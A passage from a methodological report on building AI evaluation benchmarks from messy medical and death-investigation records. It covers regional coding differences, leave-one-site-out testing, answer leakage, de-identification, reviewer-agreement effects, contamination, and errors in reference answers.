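Keeping only deaths with both narratives would exclude more than half of the deaths in hospices and care homes. The benchmark would then be a poor test of whether a model can recognize the circumstances of people who die there.

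Missing narratives also varied with the race, ethnicity and education of the person who died. After adjusting for the year, the place of death and whether there was an autopsy, Mezuk and colleagues found that Native Americans and Alaska Natives had 2.3 times the odds of lacking a coroner or medical examiner narrative, compared with non-Hispanic white people. Black, Hispanic and Asian people were more likely to lack a police narrative but less likely to lack a coroner or medical examiner narrative. More educated people were less likely to lack a narrative.

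Among cases that had narratives, older people's were shorter. Coroner and medical examiner narratives were about 6% shorter for Black people than for white people, and about 5% longer for people with doctorates than for people who had finished only high school. These differences are small, around 50 characters in a typical narrative. Mezuk and colleagues didn't check the content, and a short narrative can contain everything important, so we can't tell from the study whose circumstances the abstractors left out.

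Geography appears to matter more than these personal characteristics. Mezuk and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation that lies between states rather than within them. The correlation for whether a narrative was missing was 0.48 for police narratives and 0.57 for coroner and medical examiner narratives. The correlations for length were 0.43 and 0.35, respectively. Abstractors in states that had joined recently wrote less, perhaps because they had less experience or weaker ties with local police.

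### Training with and without a state's own records

Even if every state wrote equally full narratives, abstractors could still code them differently. Wang and colleagues tested for this using data on 267,804 suicides. They chose three yes-or-no variables, which record whether the person had a family relationship, mental health or physical health crisis in the two weeks before death. The manual tells abstractors to record a crisis if either the police or the coroner's report indicates one.

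Abstractors recorded similar family arguments differently in two records. In one, the person had argued with their parents the night before about a school suspension, and the abstractor recorded a family relationship crisis. In the other, a father had withdrawn his daughter from college and the two had argued the night before, but the abstractor recorded no crisis.

The test is based on the idea that if two states apply the same rules, a model trained on one state's records should do equally well on the other's. For each state, Wang and colleagues trained BioBERT, a small language model specialized in biomedical text, to predict the abstractors' answers from the narratives. They trained one version only on other states' records. For two more versions, they replaced some of those records with ones from the target state, keeping the training sets the same size. These two mixtures differed only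 in which records came first.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of the model's "yes" answers that match the record) and recall (*R*, the share of recorded crises that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The effect of local data is then

ΔF1 = average F1 of the two mixtures − F1 with other states only

On average, adding the target state's records improved F1 by 5.4% on that state's test cases and lowered it by 1.1% on other states' cases. The averages hide a big difference between the variables, which have these names in the paper's text:

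| Variable | Better on the state's own cases | Worse on other states' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health crisis | 36 of 43 states (84%) | 30 of 43 (70%) |
| Family relationship crisis | 13 of 40 (33%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Mental health crisis | 13 of 39 (33%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |

(Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico count as states here. The analysis left out any state with fewer than ten recorded crises of that kind.)

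If local records made no difference, about half of the states would still improve by chance. For two of the three variables, only 33% did, so the evidence of regional differences comes mainly from the other one, for which 84% improved. Wang and colleagues also write that about half of the states improved, but that figure is the average across the three variables.

Some of the state results are also very noisy. The researchers kept equal numbers of "yes" and "no" records for each state and used a tenth of them as test cases. A state with ten recorded crises would have had twenty records and about two test cases. The small drop on other states' cases is ambiguous too, because the mixtures contained fewer training records from those states.

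It is unclear which variable produced the strong result. The text describes 1,077 Ohio records as concerning family relationship crises, but the table of suspected errors lists them under physical health. The journal article's table of state counts also lists them under physical health. The preprint, *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (2024), has the two headings swapped in that table. In both versions, the table that breaks down the Ohio records by age, race and sex lists 1,077 under family relationships.

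The result for 36 of 43 states probably belongs to family relationship crises, although the text attributes it to physical health. Going by the preprint's headings, exactly 43 states have at least ten family relationship crises, and 40 have at least ten physical health crises. This reading would also make some sense because deciding whether an argument amounts to a crisis takes more judgement than noting a recent cancer diagnosis.

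### Rereading 159 suspicious labels

Wang and colleagues looked for individual records that an abstractor may have coded wrongly, which a change in F1 can't identify. They mixed the target state's records with others and divided them into five parts. They trained the model on four parts, used it to predict the labels in the fifth, and rotated until every record had a prediction. They did this five times with different random divisions and flagged a label if the model's prediction differed from it every time.

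In Ohio this flagged 159 of the 1,077 labels that the text assigns to family relationship crises, or 14.8%. Two annotators trained on the national manual reread those records. They agreed well (kappa 0.893), settled their differences by discussion, and concluded that 89 of the 159 labels were wrong. In 87 of these, the abstractor had missed a crisis.

These corrections would raise recorded crises in that set from 470 to 555, or from 44% to 52% of the records. But the other 70 flagged labels were correct, so a builder shouldn't change a label just because a model disagrees with it. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues also use models to assist the people who code these records, with experts involved.

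After the corrections, F1 rose from 0.691 to 0.733 on other states' cases and from 0.679 to 0.714 on Ohio's. Simply deleting flagged labels also raised F1 on other states' cases, by an average of 2.2 points across three variables in Ohio and Colorado. However, deleting the same number of labels at random raised it by 0.95 points, so a good part of that gain did not come from finding errors.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether deleting flagged labels changed comparisons between groups. In Colorado, the odds of a recorded mental health crisis for young people relative to adults fell from 0.89 to 0.65. The 95% interval for the new figure is 0.31 to 1.36, so the change could easily be noise.

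The rereading is good evidence that Ohio's labels contain errors and that the errors tend to be missed crises. It is weaker evidence that Ohio codes differently from other states, because nobody reread a matching set from elsewhere, and other states may miss just as many crises. The annotators also didn't check the labels the model had not flagged, so the true number of errors in Ohio could be well above 89.

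### One model at six sites

The PHMRC verbal autopsy data allow a cleaner comparison between regions, because all six sites used the same written criteria to confirm causes of death. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the family's narrative, the answers to the symptom questionnaire, the person's age and sex, the name of the site and brief information about access to care. GPT-5 then had to choose from a fixed list of causes. These are its average accuracies across the sites:

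| Age group | Possible causes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 | 48.6% |
| Children | 21 | 50.5% |
| Newborns | 6 | 53.5% |

The newborn result is the least impressive of the three, because random guessing among six causes would be right 17% of the time. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models may do better.

The averages conceal a wide spread. For children, accuracy ranged from about 30% at the worst site to 60% at the best. (The paper also gives a range of 60% to 80% for newborns, which can't be right if the average is 53.5%.) For adults, the most useful comparison is between people who died of the same cause:

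| | Andhra Pradesh | Uttar Pradesh | Bohol | Dar es Salaam | Pemba | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words in narrative | 90 | 57 | 175 | 12 | 16 | 63 |
| Maternal causes | 90% | 94% | 93% | 83% | 65% | 79% |
| Stroke | 70% | 84% | 82% | 65% | – | 50% |
| Cirrhosis | 71% | 62% | 87% | 30% | – | 78% |
| Heart attack | 43% | 65% | 22% | 0% | – | 18% |
| Road traffic | 87% | 44% | 94% | 81% | 78% | 39% |
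| Drowning | 59% | 15% | 75% | 78% | 75% | – |

Longer narratives seem to improve accuracy, which across all sites was 49.4% for narratives of up to 250 characters and 63.2% for those of more than 1,000. But length can't explain the whole pattern. GPT-5 recognized 78% of adult road deaths on Pemba from narratives that averaged 16 words, but only 39% in Mexico, where they averaged 63.

In Uttar Pradesh, GPT-5 identified 15% of adult drownings but 97% of child drownings, and 44% of adult road deaths but 94% of child road deaths. Drowning shouldn't be much harder to recognize in adults than in children. The gap more likely comes from how the field team recorded or processed the adult interviews than from any local difference in the deaths. A benchmark builder who saw only the overall accuracy for Uttar Pradesh would have no reason to look for such a fault.

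### Leaving out one site

Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with models that learn from labelled deaths. They trained these models on five sites, tested them on the sixth, and repeated this until every site had been the test site. This *leave-one-site-out* design imitates the usual situation in verbal autopsy, where a health agency has deaths with confirmed causes from other places but none from its own. Splitting all the cases at random, which is more common, would let a model learn each site's patterns before the test.

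GPT-5 received only instructions and a few examples, with no training on the other five sites, so leaving out a site doesn't test it in the same way. The PHMRC data have also been public for years, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data.

One step in the GPT-5 experiment did depend on the other sites. Health agencies often care less about individual deaths than about the share of deaths due to each cause. Chen and colleagues scored this with

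accuracy of shares = 1 − Σ |estimated share − true share| / (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

where the sum runs over all causes and 1 is a perfect score. GPT-5 listed up to five likely causes for each death, and a program used the five training sites to decide how much weight each place on the list should get. For adults, this raised the average score from 0.73 to 0.77. It helped at five sites, most of all in Mexico, where the score rose from 0.71 to 0.83. On Pemba it made things worse, with a fall from 0.58 to 0.53.

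Pemba was already the hardest site on this measure. LCVA, the statistical model that Li and colleagues designed to handle differences between sites, scored 0.46 there, against an average of 0.71. The adjustment helped at the other five sites but not at Pemba, so a builder who left Pemba out would have concluded that it always helps.

### Different cases, recording habits and coding rules

"Regional variation" can mean that regions have different cases, that they record similar cases differently, or that they code similar records by different rules. A little notation helps to keep these apart. Let *Y* be what actually happened, *X* the contents of the record, and *L* the answer that a coder enters. Then

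p(*Y*, *X*, *L*) = p(*Y*) × p(*X* | *Y*) × p(*L* | *X*, *Y*)

| Part of the formula | What differs between regions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p(*Y*) | The cases | Malaria kills many people in one region and almost nobody in another |
| p(*X* given *Y*) | How similar cases appear in the record | Narratives are far shorter in Dar es Salaam than in Bohol |
| p(*L* given *X*, *Y*) | The coding rules, or how coders apply them | One office records an argument as a family crisis and another doesn't |

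Li and colleagues use the first two parts of this formula to explain why programs for verbal autopsy fail in new places. Many of these programs assume that the same symptoms point to the same cause everywhere. That assumption breaks down as soon as the causes become more or less common. Suppose fever occurs in 90% of malaria deaths and 30% of other deaths. If malaria causes 20% of all deaths in a region, the chance that a person who died with a fever had malaria is

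0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

If malaria causes only 2% of deaths, the same calculation gives about 6%. Two coders could therefore read identical interviews from these regions, reach different conclusions, and both be right. A test question needs to mention the region, or at least which diseases are common there. A builder who deletes place names to protect privacy should put that information back in a general form.

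Other programs allow the causes to vary but assume that each cause produces the same reported symptoms everywhere. Li and colleagues show that this assumption fails too. Among PHMRC deaths from the same cause, the share of families who reported trouble breathing, or that the person drank alcohol, differed greatly between sites. These differences can come from the patients as well as from recording habits. People in some of these places probably drink less, and patients who reach hospital late may have worse symptoms. The second part of the formula therefore mixes real differences between patients with differences in how people describe them, and separating the two requires outside information such as a health survey.

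Coding rules are easiest to study when two organizations judge the same deaths. *Why Do We Agree to Disagree?* compares coroners' verdicts of intentional self-harm with the decisions of researchers who ran a separate suicide register, for deaths in Queensland, Australia, from 2001 to 2015. The coroners had to meet a stricter legal standard, while the researchers used broader criteria designed for health research. They agreed on a high percentage of deaths, but measures of inter-rater reliability were low. They were more likely to disagree about the deaths of women and of people in complicated circumstances, such as those with dementia.

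The two sides in Queensland answered slightly different questions. A benchmark that used both sets of answers would have to explain the rule behind each, as with the PHMRC definition of preterm deaths.

### Using a held-out region to tell them apart

A lower score in a held-out region doesn't by itself show which of these differences caused it. Wang and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of inconsistent coding, but a model trained on Ohio's records also learns what kinds of death occur there and how Ohio's abstractors write. A few extra comparisons would distinguish between these explanations.

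Differences in cases are the simplest to remove. Suppose a model gets 80% of injury deaths and 40% of infectious deaths right in every region. It will score 70% in a region where injuries make up three-quarters of the cases and 50% where they make up one-quarter. The 20-point gap disappears if the builder reports accuracy for each cause or gives both regions the same mix of causes. Both methods require reliable causes of death and enough cases of each, and neither can correct for one region having more severe cases of the same disease.

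To study recording habits and coding rules, a builder can write the instructions using the other regions and then run the model on the held-out region three times:

| What the model receives | What an improvement over the previous row suggests |
|---|---|
| The record and the general coding manual | – |
| The same, plus a guide to local forms and abbreviations | The model had trouble with local recording habits |
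| The same, plus worked examples with local answers | The region has its own coding rules, or the guide missed some habits |

The last row remains ambiguous because local worked examples show the model how a region writes its records as well as how it codes them. One team of coders should recode a random sample of records from every region under the same manual, without seeing the original answers. If the model's scores differ less between regions on the recoded answers, the regions were coding differently. Wang and colleagues did part of this when their annotators reread Ohio's flagged labels. Including unflagged records, and records from a few other states, would have shown whether Ohio was unusual.

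Extra worked examples can improve a score anywhere, as they did on BRIDGE by teaching models the annotators' conventions. The builder should therefore repeat the last test with examples from a different region. Local examples are evidence of a local difference only if they improve the score more than the examples from the other region do.

All of these comparisons need enough cases. With 100 cases from each of two regions and accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval around the difference in accuracy is about 14 percentage points either way. The builder may have to combine small regions, preferably grouping them by type of death investigation or record software rather than by location alone. If the source identifies the hospital or the abstractor, the builder can hold out individual hospitals or abstractors in the same way, since two abstractors in one office may differ more than two states do.

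## Turning records into test items without tidying them

A builder who has found a source with reliable answers and good coverage still has to turn its records into questions. That usually means choosing cases, setting the point at which the model must decide, cutting later text that reveals the answer, removing identifying details, writing the task and asking experts to review the result. Each step has a good reason, but it can also remove the gaps and contradictions that made the records worth using.

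Six medical benchmarks build their test items in very different ways. PhysicianBench and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) both start from Stanford e-consults, in which a doctor sends a question to a specialist. PhysicianBench gives the model the patient's whole chart to search, while NOHARM turns the doctor's question into a short text. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses cardiac records from a hospital in Shanghai. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows patients from admission to discharge, using Chinese hospital records and published case reports in English. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from online medical forums that verified physicians have answered. *EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates questions automatically from the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions in three hospital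 databases.

| Benchmark | Size | Main result | What the items keep | What the builders removed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench (2026) | 100 tasks | GPT-5.5 completed 46% | A long chart with many irrelevant entries | Names, dates, wording of notes, some values and diagnoses |
| NOHARM (2025, with results from 2026) | 100 cases, 1,000 variants | Advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model | A real doctor's question, with some context missing | Many case details; any case that a specialist rejected |
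| CardioBench (2026) | 2,263 items | GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 out of 100 | Repeated measurements, drug histories, distracting details | Unresolved contradictions; questions with several good answers |
| ClinicalMC (2026) | 1,275 Chinese and 5,804 English cases | Best averages were 48% in Chinese and 50% in English | An illness that changes over several stages | Deaths, incomplete records, the original form of the English reports |
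| LiveMedBench (2026) | 2,756 cases | GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% | Some gaps in patients' accounts | Very thin accounts, threads with images, advice that the evidence contradicts |
| EHRBench (2026) | 960,067 questions | GPT-5.2 answered 70.9% correctly | Combinations of conditions in real patients | All notes; any link that the medical literature doesn't support |

The scores measure different things, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest. By late 2026, newer models had replaced all the ones named here.

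### Choosing the cases

For NOHARM, three doctors read a random sample drawn from 4,356 e-consults from 2023 and 2024. They looked for ten to twenty clinically significant e-consults with enough detail in each of ten specialties, and found 149 in total. Requiring enough detail removes the vague questions that specialists also have to deal with. PhysicianBench began with 185 candidates, and Liu and colleagues required each to involve at least two steps of reasoning and several parts of the chart. That filter favors complicated cases, so it probably makes the test items messier.

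ClinicalMC has the most drastic filters. Hou and colleagues started with 6,947 Chinese records and dropped those without key information such as a diagnosis. Of the 5,106 left, they removed 927 (18%) because the patient had died. For the English set, they started with 167,034 case reports, used GPT-4o to exclude patients who died or didn't improve, and then removed reports of patients without a diagnosis. Only 3.5% of the English reports reached the benchmark. Such a test doesn't penalize a model for treating every patient as having a diagnosable illness and being certain to recover.

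A builder can lose less information by first drawing a random sample from a defined group of records, then counting every exclusion by reason. A record with too little detail to support a diagnosis can often support a different question, such as what the doctor should find out next.

### Fixing the moment of decision

In the bleeding man's chart, the junior doctor recorded at 02:10 the wife's report that the patient was on warfarin. At 09:15 a pharmacy technician wrote that the patient had stopped his blood thinner the month before. The model is shown this conflict if it has to decide at the 10:00 ward round, but not if it has to decide at 02:30. The moment chosen therefore determines which contradictions the item contains, and a builder should choose a moment when a real person had to act.

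For an e-consult, the obvious point to cut off the record is when the primary care doctor sends the question. PhysicianBench gives the date and time in its instructions, for example 07:00 on 20 June 2022. In CardioBench, the early-warning items stop before anyone has declared an emergency, so the model has to notice that the patient is getting worse.

Other benchmarks don't preserve when each fact became known. In EHRBench, Xie and colleagues treat a whole hospital stay as one unit because, they argue, exact timestamps often reflect administrative work. But hospitals assign many diagnosis codes at discharge, so a question about treatment can list conditions that nobody had identified when the doctor chose the treatment. LiveMedBench merges the facts a patient gives anywhere in a forum thread into one account. The opening description can therefore include details that the patient gave only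 because a doctor asked, or added after getting advice.

ClinicalMC has several decision points per patient, but its main version gives the model the correct answers from earlier stages, so the model never has to work with an earlier mistake. Hou and colleagues also tested a version on 100 sampled cases that carries the model's own answers forward. Three models scored 9 to 14 points lower on the English cases, while three others gained 1 to 4 points on the Chinese ones. The English drop is partly due to the scoring, which counts everything after an error as invalid.

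### Cutting text that gives the answer away

*Answer leakage* occurs when a test item contains information that reveals the answer. The most obvious example is a discharge summary that names the cause of the bleeding. In an e-consult, it is the specialist's reply. Orders can also reveal the answer. If the doctor ordered vitamin K at 02:40, that entry shows the doctor had settled on warfarin as the cause, because vitamin K reverses warfarin but not apixaban.

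A workable rule is to keep whatever the person who made the real decision could have read at that moment, including opinions that point to the answer. A wife's report that her husband takes warfarin can also point to the answer, and the real doctor had to weigh it. The builder should go by when an entry became visible to other staff, which can be hours after the events it describes. Fields with no reliable time, such as lists of current problems, need to be checked by hand or removed.

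EHRBench uses a stricter, automatic rule. Each question tests a link between two items in the record, such as high blood sugar and insulin, and the background details may not repeat or paraphrase either one. The rule is easy to apply to nearly a million questions, but it also removes the repetition and near-synonyms that a reader of a real chart has to sort out.

No rule will remove every leak, so a doctor who doesn't know the outcome can read a sample of finished items and mark each sentence that reveals a colleague's later conclusion.

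### Removing identities

De-identification can involve much more than removing identifying details. PhysicianBench shifts dates and alters demographic details, and its appendix describes several other changes. A program added random noise to laboratory values, vital signs and measurements from scans, within limits meant to keep them plausible. It also randomly removed some diagnoses, drugs and procedure codes and added others unrelated to the task, partly to stop a model from guessing the target condition from the record's structure. A language model running inside Stanford's secure system then removed identifying details from the notes and rewrote the notes in a different style.

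The rewriting probably does the most damage. In the Penn Medicine notes, half the words repeated earlier text from the same patient's record. If a model rewrites notes one at a time, it may word identical passages differently, and the reader can no longer see that one doctor copied another. The rewriting is also likely to remove local abbreviations and typing errors. Random deletions can create contradictions between notes and tables that weren't in the original record. The noise also produces unusual values. One PhysicianBench patient has an ALT of 42.63, although laboratories usually report this liver test as a whole number.

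Wu and colleagues instead had doctors rewrite each NOHARM case by hand, adding, removing and changing details such as exact ages, laboratory values and drug lists so that nobody could match the case to a patient. Doctors are less likely than a random process to create nonsense, but they are also more likely to write a coherent story.

A builder can preserve more of the mess by replacing only the identifying words and leaving the rest of the sentence alone, including its mistakes. The same false name should replace the real one everywhere in the chart. All of a patient's dates should move by the same number of days, which keeps the intervals between them, and clock times can usually stay. These lighter changes leave a higher risk that someone recognizes the patient, so the builder may need to restrict access to the records more tightly.

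### Writing the task

A builder can leave a chart untouched and still tidy the problem by telling the model what to look for. In one PhysicianBench task, a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency (too little of certain hormones) writes to her doctor about fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and poor appetite. The model must assess her hormone replacement, and its instructions mention the distinction between primary and secondary disease, recent stresses on the body and the normal range of doses. An endocrinologist would have to think of these points unprompted. Even with these hints, Claude Opus 4.6 got the distinction between primary and secondary disease wrong and recommended a drug she didn't need.

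EHRBench goes further, turning real patients' records and prescriptions into exam questions. In the example that Xie and colleagues use to explain their method, the patient has had a tracheostomy and has high blood sugar, and the task is to choose the treatment that fits from magnesium sulfate, insulin, ceftriaxone and furosemide.

The benchmark's automatic checks also tidy the records. A language model proposes a link between two entries in a record, and a program keeps the link only if a database of published abstracts supports it and nothing there contradicts it. The program also deletes answer options marked wrong that could plausibly be right. These checks remove invented links, but they also remove doctors' unusual decisions and any choice between two reasonable drugs. One link can produce up to 16 questions with different wording and numbers of options, so the 960,067 questions could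 come from as few as about 60,000 links.

When the source contains a real question, the simplest solution is to use it. For an e-consult, that means keeping the primary care doctor's own words, even if the question is poorly worded. The builder can add instructions about the answer's format and leave out any list of things to consider.

### Expert review and the rule that everyone must agree

A benchmark needs reviewers to catch factual errors, leaks and unsafe advice, but they also tend to repair whatever makes a case hard to answer. In 61% of NOHARM cases, review led the builders to adjust the recommendations or add missing details. Wu and colleagues write that their cases preserve uncertainty and missing context, but acknowledge that they added clarifying information and that this may have improved the scores of both models and doctors.

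NOHARM admitted a case only if every specialist who reviewed it independently approved both the case and its recommendations. This sounds like a quality check, but it also selects for agreement. If a share *p* of all specialists would approve a case, and *n* of them review it independently, then

P(all approve) = *pⁿ*

Suppose a builder has 100 clear cases, each of which 95% of specialists would approve, and 100 disputed cases, each of which 60% would approve. The expected results under different rules are:

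| Rule | Clear cases kept | Disputed cases kept | Disputed share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Two of three approve | 99 | 65 | 39% |
| All three approve | 86 | 22 | 20% |
| All five approve | 77 | 8 | 9% |

The 22 disputed cases that survive, shown in the third row, are also misleading. Their reviewers happened to agree, so anyone who reads the benchmark will think the cases are settled.

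Nobody knows how strong this effect was in NOHARM. Of the 149 candidate cases, 49 were dropped, but some may have been dropped only because the builders wanted exactly ten per specialty. Three physicians later rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and for actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, their ratings fell within three adjacent points 95.5% of the time. These cases had already passed a test of agreement, so specialists would probably agree less on an ordinary week's e-consults.

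NOHARM keeps some disagreement within its cases, since its scale has a middle band for actions of uncertain value. It also adds back some irrelevant detail. For each case, a language model suggested 20 changes, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists picked ten that should not affect the advice. All the models did worse on these variants. Because the right advice stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence so far that irrelevant detail by itself lowers scores.

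Li and colleagues explicitly excluded disagreement from CardioBench by dropping records whose contradictions prevented a defensible answer and revising or removing items with several equally good answers. Sixteen cardiologists wrote the items and two senior cardiologists reviewed them all, yet the ethics questions look faulty. The seven models averaged 17.3% on them, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The paper lists ambiguous options and errors in the answer key among the possible reasons, and calls for an audit.

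A better rule would let any reviewer veto a case for a factual error, a leak or a danger to patients, but not for a difference of opinion. If reviewers disagree about the right course of action, the builder can keep the case and publish their separate verdicts.

### Bug reports as case records

SWE-bench, an existing software benchmark, uses problem reports from open-source projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests, based on the change the project's developers made, then check whether the fix works.

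Many of the reports in SWE-bench were vague. In August 2024, OpenAI released a cleaned version with the help of the benchmark's creators. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that professional developers screened the problems for clear descriptions and fair tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 developers took part and three reviewed each problem. Of the 1,699 problems they reviewed, 500 were included in the new version and 71% were left out.

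OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes three kinds of fault the screening targeted. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct fixes. Some reports could be read in several ways, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests could fail because of the computer's setup, such as its version of Python.

Removing a test that rejects correct work loses nothing, because the test is a wrong reference answer. Removing vague reports makes the benchmark less realistic, because developers get them all the time and write back to ask what the person meant. SWE-bench gave the model no one to ask and no view of the tests, so solving a vague report was partly guesswork. A builder who wants to keep such reports has to change the rules, for example by letting the model ask a simulated user questions.

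The screening didn't keep the benchmark useful for long. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the most capable models and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. When OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that wrote a correct fix every time could fail all 82 and score 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

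Problems appeared even faster with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 30% of those tasks, including missing requirements that the hidden tests enforced.

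Something similar could happen with medical benchmarks. Three careful reviewers missed many faults that became obvious once strong models kept failing the same items. Builders should therefore plan to reread the items that strong models keep failing after release and publish corrections.

### Privacy and contamination

Hospitals seldom publish unedited records because deleting names isn't enough to conceal patients' identities. A note can mention a relative, an employer or a local accident anywhere, and a rare disease combined with an age and a town may identify someone. Benchmark builders can edit heavily and publish everything, as with PhysicianBench, or edit lightly and restrict access. Researchers who want to use MIMIC, for example, have to complete training and sign an agreement. The most restrictive option is to keep the records inside the hospital and run the models there.

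Restricted access also helps prevent *contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers. EHRBench includes a private dataset from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta alongside two releases of MIMIC. The models' average accuracy was 58.3% and 57.7% on the MIMIC releases and 55.5% on the private data. Large-scale memorization should have produced a bigger gap, and differences between the patients in each dataset could explain a gap this small.

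Wu and colleagues published 30% of NOHARM and kept the rest private. To see how scores would look if a model had access to the answers, they gave one model the public cases with their answers and trained another on them. Both scored nearly perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed that pattern. This check works only while the private cases stay private, but every test run sends them to a company's servers. When testing specialized clinical tools, Wu and colleagues asked the companies not to store the data.

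Recent cases also guard against contamination, because a model can't have trained on something written after its training data ends. LiveMedBench adds new cases every week. Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on the full set with its score on cases from after its cutoff, and 32 of 38 models did worse on the newer cases, by at most 4 points. They take this as confirmation of widespread contamination, but all the models faced much the same new cases, which may be harder. A model can also fail on new cases because medical advice has changed since it was trained.

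One of their experiments supports that second explanation, at least for some models. On cases from January 2026, Qwen3-14B scored 8.7%, against 15.5% on the full set. With access to medical literature, it recovered to 15.5%. Looking up literature wouldn't make up for not having memorized the forum threads, so the model probably lost those points because it lacked knowledge. But GPT-5.2 recovered only 0.3 of its 2.4 lost points. The experiment would be more convincing if the models had also had access to the literature for the older cases.

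ClinicalMC has a weaker check for memorization. Its English cases come from published reports, and Hou and colleagues tested two models that had trained on those same reports. Both averaged under 13%, but their scores of zero on several tasks suggest that they couldn't produce answers in the required form. If so, the low averages don't show whether the models had memorized the cases.

For a hospital benchmark, the practical course is to reserve the most recent months of records for the private part and replace them regularly. New records also reflect changes in treatment and record software.

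### A record of changes to publish

Few benchmark papers let a reader work out how an item differs from its source, and claims of realism can rest on odd evidence. Hou and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn case reports into hospital notes and to write the initial treatment plans that the reports lacked. They call the notes more coherent and closer to real hospital data because a model trained on discharge summaries gave them a perplexity of 6, against 72 for the original reports (lower means more predictable wording). This shows that the notes are worded like discharge summaries, but not that they contain the omissions and contradictions of real ones.

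A log of changes would be more informative. For the bleeding man's chart, it might look like this:

| Step | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | The group sampled, and the number of exclusions for each reason | 400 overnight admissions for bleeding, drawn at random; 12 excluded as unreadable |
| Moment of decision | The time, and who had to act then | 10:00, the doctor leading the ward round |
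| Leaks | Every entry removed, with its time | Discharge summary; a pharmacist's note from 14:20 |
| Identities | What changed, by what method, and whether anyone rewrote the notes | Dates moved by 211 days; wife's name replaced; wording and typing errors kept |
| Task | The original question and the final wording | "Why is the INR up?", plus a limit of 200 words |
| Review | Each reviewer's first verdict, and every edit that followed | Two approved; one wanted the medication list corrected; builder left it as it was |
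| Known defects | Gaps and contradictions left in on purpose | Outdated medication list; no repeat INR; antibiotic not named |
| Release | Dates of the records, who can see them, and later corrections | Written in autumn 2026; private until 2028 |

Some entries in the item-by-item log could reveal the answer or the patient's identity, so the builder may have to keep the log with the private data and publish only totals for the whole benchmark.

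The log lists the changes but doesn't show how much easier they made the test. To measure that, the builder can run a few models inside the hospital on the original and edited versions of a sample of items, and publish the difference in scores.

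## Setting the correct answer when the record is wrong or unclear

The medication list in the bleeding man's chart names apixaban, which he probably wasn't taking. Suppose a test asks which blood thinner he was taking, and the builder has confirmed with his pharmacy that it was warfarin. The outdated list is then an error in the input, and handling it is part of the test, so a model that answers apixaban should lose a point. If the builder instead copies the reference answer from the list, the reference is wrong, and a model that correctly works out that he was taking warfarin loses the point.

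An error in the input makes a test harder, but an error in the reference answer corrupts the score because models get credit for wrong answers. Messy records make both errors more likely, since an entry that misleads a model can also mislead the people who set the answers.

Whether a reference answer is wrong depends on the exact question. For the note that wrongly mentioned skin staples, "staples" is correct if the question is which method the note's author recorded, but wrong if the question is how the surgeon closed the wound. *Who labels best?*, a study of scan reports about blood clots in the lungs, uses the first kind of question. Its reference is the content of the report, so the two radiologists who settled unclear entries used the text, not the images. This saves a lot of work, but the scores measure only how well a model extracts what a radiologist wrote.

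### A model against the abstractors

Ranjit and colleagues measured how far errors in the reference answers can distort a score, using suicides in the US violent death reporting system. They chose 50 yes-or-no variables, of which 36 describe circumstances such as a school problem and 14 describe crises shortly before the death. Each model received both the coroner's and police narratives, with instructions adapted from the official coding manual, and had to give its reasoning and an answer. For each variable, the researchers drew 500 narratives, half of which abstractors had coded "yes".

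The best of five open models, Llama-3-70B from 2024, matched the abstractor's answer 85% of the time, and 82% of the time on a random sample of 1,000 narratives, where "yes" is much rarer. Agreement was 98% on whether someone had pulled a trigger unintentionally, which a narrative usually states outright, but only 67% on whether the person had a mental health problem.

In some of the other 15% of cases, the abstractor may have been wrong, though these cases are usually counted as model errors. Ranjit and colleagues tested this on six variables with low agreement, including depressed mood, family stress and mental health problems. They sampled 150 narratives on which the model and the abstractor disagreed and 150 on which they agreed. A suicide prevention expert on their team, with 15 years of experience, coded all 300 without seeing either answer. The expert found the abstractor's answer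 inconsistent with the narrative in 38% of the disagreements and 13% of the agreements.

### Correcting the measured score

With a yes-or-no variable, these two error rates are enough to correct the model's score. When the model and the abstractor agree, they are right or wrong together. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *a* is the share of cases on which they agree, *e₁* the abstractor's error rate in those cases and *e₂* the error rate in the rest, then

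model's accuracy = *a*(1 − *e₁*) + (1 − *a*)*e₂*

Assume they agree on 65% of cases, which is close to the average of 67% for these six variables:

| | Share of cases | Abstractor right, according to the expert | Model right, according to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 65% | 87% | 87% |
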